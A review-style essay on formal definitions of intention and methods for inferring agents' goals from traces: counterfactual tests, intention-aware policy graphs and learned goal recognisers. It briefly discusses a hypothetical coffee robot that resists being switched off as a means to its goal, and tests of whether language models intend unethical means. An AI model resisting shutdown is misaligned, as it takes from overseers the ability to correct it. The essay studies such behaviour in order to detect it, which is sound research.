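So far the definition identifies only what the agent intends to affect. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that the agent intends a particular result only if it considers the result possible and no other possible result has a higher expected utility. As they concede, this sounds wrong for long shots, since it would be odd to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket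 intends to win the jackpot rather than hopes to.

### Particular outcomes in particular circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the best possible result may be one the agent can't influence. They imagine a program that recommends videos and earns a reward when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program its highest reward whatever it recommends. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the program intends the user to "watch" only when the user is asleep.

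Their own definition makes an outcome certain only in the circumstances where this is needed. It compares policies, and a policy may be as simple as a single action. An agent with policy π intends to cause an outcome in given circumstances if there are a set of outcomes Y, a set of circumstances W for each of them, and an alternative policy π′ such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with each outcome in Y fixed, within its W, as it would be under π,

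where the outcome in question belongs to Y, the given circumstances belong to its W, and no smaller Y or W would do. Circumstances in which the user falls asleep drop out, because fixing the outcome there changes nothing. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model.

An old philosophical example shows why it matters that the model is the agent's own. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused the death, but he didn't intend to cause it by running someone over, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was.

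Applying this definition directly requires knowing the agent's utilities and beliefs. Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version that requires neither. Under this version, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is made certain, subject to the same requirement that the sets be as small as possible. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every such intervention and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

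### Means and ends

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Both pass the test. Suppose the robber can either show the gun or keep it hidden. The money is worth 100 units, and showing the gun subtracts 20 because it risks a longer sentence, so showing it is worth 80 and hiding it is worth 0. If the clerk were already frightened enough to hand over the money, hiding the gun would be worth 100 and the robber would hide it. The robber therefore intends to frighten the clerk, despite getting no pleasure from it.

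Courts also treat the means to a goal as intended. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes an English case in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, although his final goal was nearly the opposite.

In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot told to fetch coffee gets beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. The robot intends each of these steps because it could skip any step that was certain to happen anyway. An observer who saw only the resistance might conclude that the robot wanted to stay switched on as an end in itself.

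One can tell a means from an end by securing the suspected end and seeing whether the agent still pursues the suspected means. For example, a robot fetching coffee may resist being switched off. If it stops resisting once the coffee has arrived, staying on was only a means. If it still resists, staying on is either a goal in itself or a means to some other goal.

The structure of the causal model can rule out some intentions before anyone assigns utilities. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the model contains a causal path from the agent's decision through the outcome to the agent's utility. Such a path is not sufficient for intention. The clerk's fright lies on one for the hunter who regrets it, because it lowers that hunter's utility, yet the hunter does not intend it.

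### Testing machines

Ward and colleagues first apply the behavioural test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin, which is always at the far right in the standard levels. An agent trained by reinforcement learning on these levels learned to run to the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level, even when the coin was directly in front of it. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did not head for the end when the coin was directly in front of it. By the behavioural test, the second agent intended to get the coin and the first did not.

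The negative result is uncertain because Ward and colleagues couldn't check every combination of outcomes. They showed only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent to run right. The comparison is still useful because both agents can run right and collect the coin in a standard level, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from a trace of such a level.

They then tested GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, by adding a sentence to a prompt or changing what the user said.

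| Situation | Change | GPT-4's response | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who may be having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is already on the way | Recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | It intended the user to seek help |
| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | Stops hinting | It intended "banana" |
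| The same | The user says "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | It did not intend "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | Moves on to hinting at "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |
| A user asks for a translation of French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses to translate, having done so before | It intended the user to learn how to make the explosive |

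The last result is probably wrong, and Ward and colleagues discuss two explanations. GPT-4 may not have registered what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs as well as making the outcome certain. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to prioritize being harmless over being helpful. Its responses don't show which is correct. The same doubt applies in principle to the other four results, since any sentence that makes an outcome certain also gives the model new information. Each result also comes from a single conversation chosen to illustrate the method.

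In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) ran the test on a larger scale with multiple-choice questions. In one set, a model counts as intending to help if it picks a helpful option, such as suggesting a painkiller for a headache, and switches to another helpful option when the user has already taken a painkiller. GPT-4, two Claude models and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored nearly perfectly, and the smallest models scored lowest. However, a model could also score well by avoiding any suggestion the prompt says the user has already followed. GPT-4's own score is also partly circular because it wrote the questions.

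Another set tested whether models intend unethical means. For example, a user wants a better job, and the only suitable one belongs to their boss. A model intends the unethical means if it suggests spreading rumours about the boss in this case but doesn't when other jobs are available. No model did this consistently. But two small Llama models usually chose the unethical option in both cases, which counts as not intending it as a means. This result is not reassuring, because the test measures whether behaviour depends on an outcome, not whether the behaviour is good.

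*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts this definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone, but looks for intent in an algorithm's design instead of its responses.

### What a recogniser would have to know

All three hunters in the earlier example walk into the bank, cash a check and frighten the clerk. Their traces are identical, but only one of them intends the fright. To identify which one, a recogniser needs information about what else each hunter could have done, what each expected to happen, and what each would have done if the cash or the fright had been guaranteed regardless. A single trace doesn't provide this because it records only one choice in one set of circumstances.

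A recogniser with a causal model and the agent's utilities could calculate the choices the trace doesn't show. But if it had to infer the utilities from the same trace, its answer would depend on its assumptions about them. Further traces help if the circumstances happen to vary in the right way, for example if the hunter passes the bank one day with a wallet already full of cash. An observer can also vary the circumstances deliberately. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes analysing an agent's intentions after an accident by generating counterfactual versions of what happened, so that the verdict doesn't rest on one trace.

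Juries cannot observe intent directly either. Ashton quotes an English judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, and had to rely on what he did and said and on the circumstances. Ashton thinks algorithms may be easier to judge because people can inspect them. Inspection helps if the algorithm stores explicit predictions of what its actions will cause, but Ashton notes that some learned agents make no such predictions.

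### Objections and replies

The counterfactual definitions can give different results when the modeller describes the same events differently. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies for an exam, which lowers utility by 1. Studying leads to good grades, worth 10, and the grades lead to a job worth another 10, so studying is worth 19 overall. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and not studying would be worth 20. The student would then not study, so the grades count as intended. If only the job were certain, not studying would be worth 10 and the student would still study, so the job doesn't count as intended, which seems wrong. If the model separates the grades from the sense of accomplishment they bring, both the grades and the job count as intended.

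In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can divert it onto a loop where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. If it treats them as one event, the person intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and suggest that treating them as one event is appropriate if the person can't imagine the man surviving. This is reasonable, but it means an observer needs evidence about which outcomes the agent itself regards as separate.

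Which outcomes count as intended also depends on the alternative the action is compared with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with not working, he intends both the money and the impression. Compared with another job that pays the same but would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend. This seems to be a reason to specify the question rather than a flaw, because "Why work?" and "Why this job?" have different answers.

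Lawyers have a different objection, which is that the counterfactual test excludes some harms that can count as intended in law. In Ashton's example, taken from the Law Commission, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die. He would plant it even if they were going to die anyway, so by the counterfactual test he doesn't intend their deaths. Lawyers call this oblique intent, and in some cases it is enough for murder. Ward and colleagues reply that their definition covers only direct intent, which excludes side effects. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adds a separate definition for side effects that the agent is sufficiently confident will happen. This definition doesn't refer to the agent's utilities, which may make it easier to apply. Defining direct and oblique intent separately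 seems right, since an agent can be to blame for harm that was not part of its reasons for acting.

It is also unclear which machines can intend anything. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies Duff's legal definition of intention, under which an agent intends a result if it wants the result, believes its action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Agents that have learned which actions are rewarded, without learning to predict what the actions do, arguably meet these conditions, but the paper concedes that this may use the word "belief" too loosely. The behavioural test avoids the question of belief, but almost anything that adapts passes it, including a thermostat that switches the heating off when the sun warms the room. Ward and colleagues reply that the test is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent,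 and admit that it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

Even a clear pass shows only that an outcome was a reason for the agent's choice. It doesn't show commitment in Bratman's sense, because an agent can act for a reason and later drop the goal. Researchers can measure persistence with policy graphs, which they build from many traces of the same agent.

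## Can intentions be recovered from the traces of an opaque agent?

Measuring persistence takes many traces, and with an opaque agent an observer has nothing else. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reviewed the available methods in February 2024 and concluded that inferring such an agent's intentions from observation alone was an unsolved problem, and possibly an unsolvable one. They argued that the established methods need information the observer doesn't have:

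- Some need the agent's plans or the structure of its tasks. For example, an automated pilot from 1996 infers an opponent's goals by tracing its moves through a ready-made hierarchy of problems.
- Others work out plans during the observation instead of looking them up, but need a planner designed for the task.
- Methods based on POMDPs, including one that predicts where a wheelchair user wants to go, need an explicit model of how the agent makes decisions.

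A few preliminary methods need less information about the agent. One reasons by analogy, and researchers tested it in a stag hunt, a game in which players must cooperate to catch the larger prey. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggested first reconstructing the agent's decision process from observations, then inferring intentions from the reconstruction. Seven months later, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presented a method of this kind, which requires no access to the agent's program, reward function or training.

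### Turning traces into a graph

A policy graph summarises many traces of one agent as a network. Each node is a simplified state, and each arrow stands for an action and the state that followed it. Hayes and Shah used the approach in 2017 to explain robot controllers. To build a graph, an analyst takes three steps:

1. Record the agent's actions and the states of its world, in as much detail as possible, because a later analysis may need to simplify them differently.
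2. Choose predicates, which are statements about a state that a person can read, such as "the agent is holding an onion". Two states that agree on every predicate become one node.
3. Count how often each action and next state followed each node.

Suppose the agent was in state s 100 times, and on 80 of those occasions it moved right and reached state s′. The estimated probability of that step is 0.8. In general,

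P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | a, s),

where the first factor describes the agent's policy and the second describes how the world responds to action a.

The graph assumes that the agent's next action depends only on its current simplified state, so it misrepresents an agent that is still learning or one that acts on memories that no predicate describes. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable when a model lacks the factors behind an agent's decisions. Adding predicates reduces this risk, but each new true-or-false predicate can double the number of states, which leaves fewer observations for each one.

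Early policy graphs explained an action only by the state in which the agent took it. For example, they might explain a robot's move north by the fact that it was carrying a part and was south of the delivery point. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare this to asking a cook why they put a pot on the hob and hearing that the pot was full and the hob was free. Most people would rather hear the cook's goal, such as making pasta.

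### From desires to intentions

The graph contains no goals, so the analyst must propose them. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call each proposed goal a desire and define it as a pair ⟨S_d, a_d⟩, where S_d is a set of states and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire in those states. For a cleaning robot's desire to recharge, S_d might contain every state in which its battery is low and it is next to the charger, and a_d would be docking.

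An analyst can use the graph to quickly check a hypothesized desire by measuring how often the agent is in S_d and how often it takes action a_d when it is there. If a robot with a low battery never docks when it is next to the charger, the analyst can drop the hypothesis that it desires to dock.

These checks cover only the moments when the agent could fulfil the desire at once. To cover the rest, the method gives every state s a value I_d(s), which is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire from there:

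I_d(s) = the sum, over all paths p from s to a state in S_d, of P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p).

P(p) is the product of the probabilities of the steps along the path. The sum excludes paths on which the agent fulfils the desire midway, because including them would make it the expected number of fulfilments. Following Cohen and Levesque, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues hold that an agent intends to fulfil a desire if it can do so and has committed to doing so. In their view, the world's responses in the graph show whether it can, and the agent's policy shows its commitment.

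The program computes the values backwards from S_d. Suppose an agent holding an onion and facing a pot puts the onion in with probability 0.9, so that state has a value of 0.9. An agent holding an onion one step away reaches that state with probability 0.8. If an agent that turns aside at either point never comes back, the value one step away is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The analyst then chooses a commitment threshold C between 0 and 1, and attributes an intention to the agent only in states with a value of at least C. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, describe the threshold as the observer's scepticism. Two measures depend on it:

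- Interpretability is the share of the time that the agent spends in states with an attributed intention.
- Reliability is the average value of those states, weighted by how much time the agent spends in each. It estimates how likely the agent is to fulfil an attributed intention.

Suppose the agent spends 25% of its time one step from the pot, 20% facing the pot, and the rest in states with a value of zero.

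| Threshold | Where the agent has an attributed intention | Interpretability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One step away and facing the pot | 45% | 80% |
| 0.8 | Facing the pot | 20% | 90% |
| 0.95 | Nowhere | 0% | Undefined |

Lowering the threshold lets the analyst explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out wrong.

The formula sets no deadline, which is a problem for agents that repeat their tasks. If an agent always returns to the pot eventually and sometimes puts an onion in, every state has a value of 1, because the agent is certain to add another onion at some point. In practice, the program stops following a path when its contribution falls below a cutoff, usually 0.0001. This removes long paths, so the cutoff acts as an implicit deadline and can change which intentions the analyst attributes to the agent.

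### Asking what, why and how

The values let an analyst answer three kinds of question. "What does the agent intend to do?" returns every desire at or above the threshold. "Why did it take action a?" compares the expected value after the action with the value before it:

expected increase = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the possible next states s′.

If stepping towards the pot always works, it raises the value from 0.72 to 0.9, so the answer is that the agent stepped forward to put the onion in. Some actions, like buying a lottery ticket, are gambles that usually leave the agent further from its goal. For these, the method reports the probability that the value increases and the expected value if it does.

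The answer to "How will it fulfil the desire?" is a path through the graph. One way to find the path is to always move to the reachable state with the highest value. Another is to sample many random continuations, which also shows how the agent might fail.

In one example from a cooking game, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup. The value for delivering soup is 0.505, barely above the threshold of 0.5. Picking up the soup raises it by 0.08 on average, and the most promising path is to pick up the soup, move right, move down and deliver. The value is low because the agent's partner is standing near the dishes and often takes one, and the agent then tends to leave the delivery to its partner.

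The graph can't show why the agent didn't take a different action in a given state if the agent never tried that action there. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues note that explaining this requires a causal model, not just records of what happened.

### Experiments in a simulated kitchen

In the cooking game Overcooked-AI, two agents share a small kitchen. They put three onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, scoop it into a dish and deliver it. They earn points only for deliveries. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues studied five layouts and trained new agents for each. One pair learned together by reinforcement learning. In another, one agent had learned to imitate human players and its partner had learned to work with it. An agent that acted at random served as a baseline.

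Each graph summarises 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The simplest set of predicates covers what the agent is holding, the state of each pot, and the next move towards each kind of item. The researchers proposed three desires: putting an onion into an empty pot, adding an onion to a pot that already has some, and delivering soup.

In one layout, a counter separates the agents, with the onions and dishes on one side and the pots and delivery point on the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the reinforcement learning agent on the side with the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time, and its probability of fulfilling that intention averaged 91%. Its partner couldn't reach a pot or the delivery point, so it never had any of the proposed intentions. An analyst would need another desire, such as putting onions on the counter, to explain the partner's behavior.

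In a cramped kitchen with only one pot, one agent in each pair cooked soup and the other delivered it. The delivering agents had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time. When they had one, they were very likely to fulfil it, but otherwise they seemed idle.

The method also revealed a failure that the scores did not show. In a layout where each agent has its own area, an agent that imitated humans averaged 102 points with its partner. The graph showed that the partner was never in a position to fulfil any of the three desires. The partner had not learned the task, and the agent that imitated humans was earning all the points.

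### Is the graph a good model of the agent?

Researchers can test a graph by having a surrogate agent choose its actions with the probabilities in the graph, then comparing its score with the original agent's. For the agent with the 77% result, the surrogate lost only about 20 of 395 points, so the graph seems to capture most of what mattered for that agent's performance.

The agent trained to work with the human imitator gave a very different result in the same layout. With the simplest predicates, its surrogate lost all of the pair's 108 points. Adding a predicate for what the partner was holding did not help, but adding the partner's position instead restored the full score. The simplest graph therefore lacked something essential to this agent's behaviour. Yet Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues found that interpretability and reliability in this layout hardly differed between the sets of predicates.

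Both measures can miss such a failure because they come from the graph's own probabilities. A reliability of 91% is a prediction by the model, and a poor model can make confident predictions. A more informative test would be to attribute intentions in new traces and count how often the agent went on to fulfil them.

Another possible test is entropy, which here measures how uncertain the agent's next action is in each state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use a toy example to show why low average entropy is not enough. An agent is rewarded for going up at a green light and penalised for going up at a red one. It always goes up at green, always goes left at yellow, and picks any direction except up at red. Green lights are rare. One graph separates green from the other colours, and another separates red. The second has lower average entropy, because the agent's random choices at red create most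 of the uncertainty. But it merges green with yellow, so it doesn't show that the agent goes up only at green. A proposed desire such as "go up at green" would direct the analyst's attention to green.

### Stretches without an explanation

When the analyst plots the values over a new trace, two kinds of gap can appear. In an unintentional stretch, no desire reaches the threshold. The agent may have no goal, or it may have one that nobody has proposed. In an unfulfilled stretch, an intention appears but the agent drops it or takes very long to act on it. The agent may have a conflicting goal or be acting irrationally, or the predicates may merge two states in which it behaves differently.

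The analyst examines these stretches, adds desires or changes the predicates, and builds the graph again. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues show one run by the agent trained with the human imitator, in the layout divided by a counter:

| Steps | What the values showed | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | Intentions to add onions to both pots | The agent had no consistent preference between them and finally chose one |
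| 200 to 280 | No intention | Both pots held soup, but the partner kept passing onions instead of a dish |
| 300 to the end | Behaviour that didn't fit the proposed desires, then a state missing from the graph | The agent stood beside the delivery point with soup in hand and kept trying to pick up an onion |

Explaining the second stretch doesn't require attributing a new desire to the agent, because it could do nothing useful without a dish. According to the 2025 paper, this agent spent 80% of its time waiting for its partner to pass it onions. An agent can therefore have low interpretability because it lacks opportunities to act, rather than because it lacks goals.

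The final stretch is more puzzling. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to keep the counter clear, since onions on it leave no room for dishes, and had never before held soup while an onion was in the way. This is plausible, and "clear the counter" could be the next desire on the list, but the graph can't confirm it because its traces never included that situation.

### Driving data

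*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 830 urban driving scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds, with two observations per second. People drove the cars, so the study tests the method in a more complex world but not on an opaque machine.

Eleven predicates describe the car's speed, steering and position, along with nearby signs, crosswalks, pedestrians and other road users. The researchers proposed both safe and unsafe desires, and extended the definition so that any of several actions can fulfil a desire. They again used a threshold of 0.5.

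| Desire | Share of time with an attributed intention | Probability of fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Any safe desire | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Braking or stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk | 1.0% | 83.6% |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2% | 85.9% |
| Ignoring a stop sign | 3.2% | 90.2% |
| Any desire | 75.7% | 92.0% |

The high overall figures are due in large part to "lane keeping", the only desire that the researchers attributed often. A moving car fulfils it by going straight, accelerating or braking while pointing forward in its lane, so knowing that a driver intends to keep to the lane is little help in predicting what the driver will do next. Neither measure penalises vague desires, and a desire to do anything at all in any state would score 100% on both.

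The figure for ignoring stop signs is also hard to interpret. A moving car fulfils this desire whenever it is near a stop sign and takes any action other than braking or stopping. A driver who coasts towards the sign for half a second and then stops would fulfil the unsafe desire and then the safe one. An analyst would have to check whether drivers eventually stopped before concluding that they meant to ignore the signs.

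The method was more useful for finding errors in the data. In one scene, a driver starts changing lanes to the left, but the intention appears too late in the graph. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a piece of lane divider missing from the dataset's map. They also found no intention to stop at a stop sign, or to ignore one, in any night scene. They suggest that the night scenes may come from areas without stop signs, or that the labels or the car's vision may be at fault.

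Later in the lane-changing scene, another car cuts in and the driver brakes. When the researchers asked why, the best answer they could get from the graph was that braking had a 20% chance of raising the value for a left lane change by 0.008. The obvious reason is that the driver wanted to avoid a collision, but avoiding collisions was not among the proposed desires. Montese and colleagues mention this explanation and plan to add such desires. The tiny increase revealed the omission here, but if braking had helped with a listed desire, the analyst would have had a convincing explanation and no reason to look for another.

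### Priorities among intentions

The driver who brakes has two goals that suddenly conflict. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes work in progress on explaining such cases by an agent's priorities. The car could pursue both the lane change and safety until the other vehicle appeared, and stopping shows that safety came first. Montese plans to map which intentions conflict, which help one another and which are independent. The work builds on *Ladder of intentions* (2025), a framework for explaining different kinds of agent in the same terms. Montese describes its questions as moving from why an agent chose an action, to why it followed a policy, to how it ranks its desires.

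Montese acknowledges that the value I_d(s) mixes how strongly the agent is drawn to a goal with how easy the goal is to reach, so it needs a correction before we can infer the agent's priorities from its choices. Montese proposes comparing I_d(s) with a "potential intention", the highest value the agent could attain if it chose every action to fulfil the desire.

In the onion example, the value one step from the pot was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 0.8 could arise in two ways.

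| Why the agent reaches the pot only 80% of the time | Value | Potential intention |
|---|---|---|
| It always steps forward, but its partner blocks it one time in five | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Nothing blocks it, but it turns away one time in five | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The blocked agent achieves 90% of what is possible and the other agent achieves 72%, although their original values are equal. Measuring each agent against what is possible looks like an improvement, but it requires knowing what would happen if the agent chose differently, and the traces may contain few examples of the alternatives.

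Cano Córdoba proposes a stricter definition. An agent shows evidence of intending to reach a set of states only if no other policy under consideration would make it more likely to get there. An agent can therefore intend an unlikely outcome if it does everything possible to bring it about, but a likely outcome doesn't qualify if the agent could easily have made it likelier. Neither agent in the table would qualify, because both sometimes fail to put the onion in the pot when facing it. The definition assumes an agent that has perfect knowledge and acts optimally, so it is too strict for one that makes mistakes or has to balance several goals.

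### How far a person's hypotheses shape the result

*Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour* (Gimenez-Abalos, 2024), a research plan, describes policy graphs as having solved the problem of explaining an agent's actions and goals. The claim is too strong for goals, because a person has to propose them. That person also chooses the predicates, and can only test desires that the predicates can express.

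Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that relying on people to propose the agent's desires is a limitation, but they also defend it. A program that searched the traces for goals might pick up meaningless correlations, and someone would still have to work out why the agent would want the things it found. People already understand the desires they propose, and they can use the graph to test them. A person who knows little about the domain can start with a poor list and improve it by examining the parts of the traces it doesn't explain.

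This test guards well against imagining goals the agent doesn't have, as Heider and Simmel's students did with triangles, because a desire the agent never acts on will fail. The test is weaker when two desires lead to the same actions. Suppose one agent puts onions into pots to make soup and another does it to get onions off the counter. The desire "add an onion to the pot" would pass equally well for both, and the analyst would probably assume that both were cooking.

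The predicates are also a practical limit. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues expect that simplifying chess and other games with very many states would lose essential information, and they leave such environments to future work. Recognisers that learn directly from examples can avoid handwritten predicates, but they may still need someone to specify the goals.

### Agents that succeed by chance

The random agent in the kitchen also had high reliability. When it was in a state with an attributed intention, it was likely to fulfil that intention. This is partly because reliability is an average over states whose values are at or above the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it can't fall below 50% for any agent.

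Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues reply that the random agent was in such states less than 0.1% of the time in the cramped kitchen. An analyst who looks at both measures would not mistake it for an agent with goals. Plotting one measure against the other for every threshold also clearly separates the random agent from the trained agents.

That reply works for these kitchens, where making soup takes a long series of correct actions. It would work less well where almost any behavior leads to the same outcome. A robot in a narrow corridor with a charger at the end may often reach it just by bumping around. A fairer test would compare each agent's values with those of a random agent in the same states, and count only the difference as possible evidence of an intention.

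### Likely outcomes that nobody intends

An agent may bring about an outcome far more often than chance without intending it. Suppose a hunter often walks into a bank with a rifle to cash a check, and an analyst watching him proposes "frighten the clerk" as a desire. The clerk is frightened nearly every time, so the desire gets a high value in every state on the way to the bank. Comparing that value with the potential intention doesn't help, because walking in with a rifle may be the surest way to frighten a clerk. Cano Córdoba's definition has the same problem. To tell a side effect from a reason, an observer needs something like the test by Ward and colleagues, which checks whether the agent would act differently if the outcome were already certain.

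The values are also an imperfect measure of commitment. An agent that reaches its goal by the first route every time gets a high value without having to persist. The states that follow a setback, such as a blocked path, would give better evidence, because there the agent either looks for another way or gives up. A policy graph contains this evidence if the traces include enough setbacks, but a single state's value adds all the routes together.

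Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that some agents may have no explicit intentions, but argue that what matters in practice is whether an attribution is useful, reliable and easy to understand. This is persuasive if the purpose is to work alongside an agent, since someone sharing a kitchen with it mostly needs to know whether it will bring the soup. The argument is less persuasive for assigning responsibility after an accident, which Montese and colleagues give as one reason to study a vehicle's intentions. Whether a driver meant to ignore a pedestrian or failed to notice one can matter a great deal in court, and both drivers could produce the same graph.

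## Do learned recognisers and language models do better?

To build a policy graph, an analyst has to choose the predicates and propose the desires. A learned recogniser replaces some of this work with examples. In the simplest design, it learns from thousands of traces, each labelled with the agent's goal, to predict the label from the trace. Nobody has to specify what an action requires or achieves.

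Researchers call this model-free goal recognition, because the recogniser starts without a domain model. In their 2024 survey, Amado and colleagues distinguish two approaches. "Model-approximate" recognisers use the examples to learn a domain model or a plan library, then apply the established methods to it. They need many varied examples, since the learned model will lack any action that the examples don't include. "Model-agnostic" recognisers infer the goal directly from the trace. They either classify the trace or learn how to reach each candidate goal and compare the learned behaviour with what the agent did.

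### Classifying labelled traces

*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) presents GRNet, a neural network that takes a list of action names and predicts the facts that make up the goal. In a block-stacking domain with 22 blocks, there are 968 possible actions and 506 possible facts, such as "F is on C". GRNet gives each fact a score between 0 and 1, then adds up the scores of the facts in each candidate goal and chooses the goal with the highest total.

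Suppose the agent picks up C, stacks it on B and picks up F. In Chiari and colleagues' illustration, the totals are:

| Candidate goal | Scores of its facts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| C on B, F on C | 1.000 + 0.017 | 1.017 |
| G on H, H on F | 0.000 + 0.003 | 0.003 |

A drawback of adding the scores is that a goal can never have a lower total than a smaller goal it contains, because no score is negative. If "C on B" were also a candidate by itself, it could at best tie with the larger goal.

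GRNet works without information about how the blocks were arranged at the start. It took 0.06 seconds per problem on average, compared with 1.16 for Pereira and colleagues' landmark method, which scores each goal by which of its necessary conditions the agent has achieved. GRNet was more accurate in all six test domains. With 30% of the actions visible, it identified the goal in 53% to 77% of problems, depending on the domain, compared with 39% to 69% for the landmark method. With 70% visible, the ranges were 83% to 96% for GRNet and 76% to 90% for the landmark method.

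These results required 55,000 labelled training traces per domain. Chiari and colleagues generated the traces with a planner, so someone still had to write a domain model, although GRNet doesn't use it during recognition. In the one domain where they varied the amount of training data, training on a fifth of the traces gave an accuracy below 40%, even with 70% of the actions visible. Doubling the full set improved accuracy only slightly.

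A classifier also learns how common each goal is, which most planning methods ignore. This helps if the training traces resemble the ones it is later used on. But if a planner generated the training traces for randomly chosen goals, the goal frequencies reflect that random choice rather than any agent's habits.

Training can also make a classifier overconfident. For each example, training pushes all the probability onto the labelled goal. *WoRD* (2026) argues that this happens even when the observations fit several goals, as with a pedestrian partway across a junction with four exits. A classifier that sees the same opening moves lead to different goals should in principle learn to divide its probability among them, but a large network may memorise individual traces instead. *WoRD* evaluates each candidate goal separately with a generative model of paths, but it still needs the list of candidates.

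Another way to use past examples is to reason by analogy. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) compares an analogy-based recogniser with a planner-based one and one that treats plans as a grammar. None was best in every condition. The planner-based recogniser did well when it had information about the agent's internal reasoning, and the grammar-based one did better with less of this information. Missing and incorrect observations made all three less accurate, but the analogy-based recogniser's accuracy fell more slowly.

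### Goals missing from the training data

A network that produced the goal itself would not need a list of candidates. In *LSTM-Based Goal Recognition in Latent Space*, Amado, Aires and colleagues (2018) tried this on picture puzzles such as sliding tiles and the Tower of Hanoi. Their recogniser compresses each picture into 36 ones and zeros, reads the sequence, and outputs 36 numbers that represent the finished puzzle. In a small test of about six problems per puzzle, it recognised every goal when the goals had appeared in training and half of the states were visible.

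When the goals were new, the recogniser got none of 150 problems right. Its outputs were 49% to 58% correct on the researchers' measure of closeness. Flipping a coin for each of the 36 numbers would score about 50%, if the measure compares them one by one. Training on every goal is hardly practical, because the sliding puzzle has 362,880 possible arrangements by the researchers' count, and their largest training set had 2,520 traces.

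GRNet does better on new problems, partly because it trains on far more examples and only has to choose from a list. It can also score new combinations of familiar facts. But it can't handle facts or actions that weren't in its training data, so adding a 23rd block would require retraining.

### Learning how to reach each candidate goal

The other model-agnostic design needs a simulator instead of labelled traces. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022), a program practises reaching each candidate goal by trial and error. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and nothing before that, and each step of delay discounts the reward by 10%. For each goal, it learns the value of each action in each state, which is the discounted reward it can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards.

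The simplest way to recognise a goal is to add up the values of the observed actions for each possible goal and choose the goal with the highest total. Suppose a bank is three steps to the right and a bakery three steps to the left, and someone takes two steps right. If the program has learned the values perfectly, these steps are worth 81 + 90 = 171 if the goal is the bank and about 66 + 59 = 125 if it is the bakery, so the recogniser infers that the person is going to the bank.

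The total tends to be higher for nearby goals. If the bakery is one step to the left and the bank ten steps to the right, a step right is worth 81 for the bakery and 39 for the bank, even though the person is walking away from the bakery. Another measure first converts the values of the actions available in a state into probabilities. The probability of stepping right is then 55% for someone who wants the bank and 45% for someone who wants the bakery.

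Amado and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems with four candidate goals each, at five levels of visibility. On average, the probability-based measure returned the true goal in 88% to 94% of the problems, depending on the domain. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 cost-based method did so in 92% to 100%, but it often returned several tied goals, and only 40% to 62% of the goals it returned were correct. The learned recogniser's main advantage was therefore in breaking ties.

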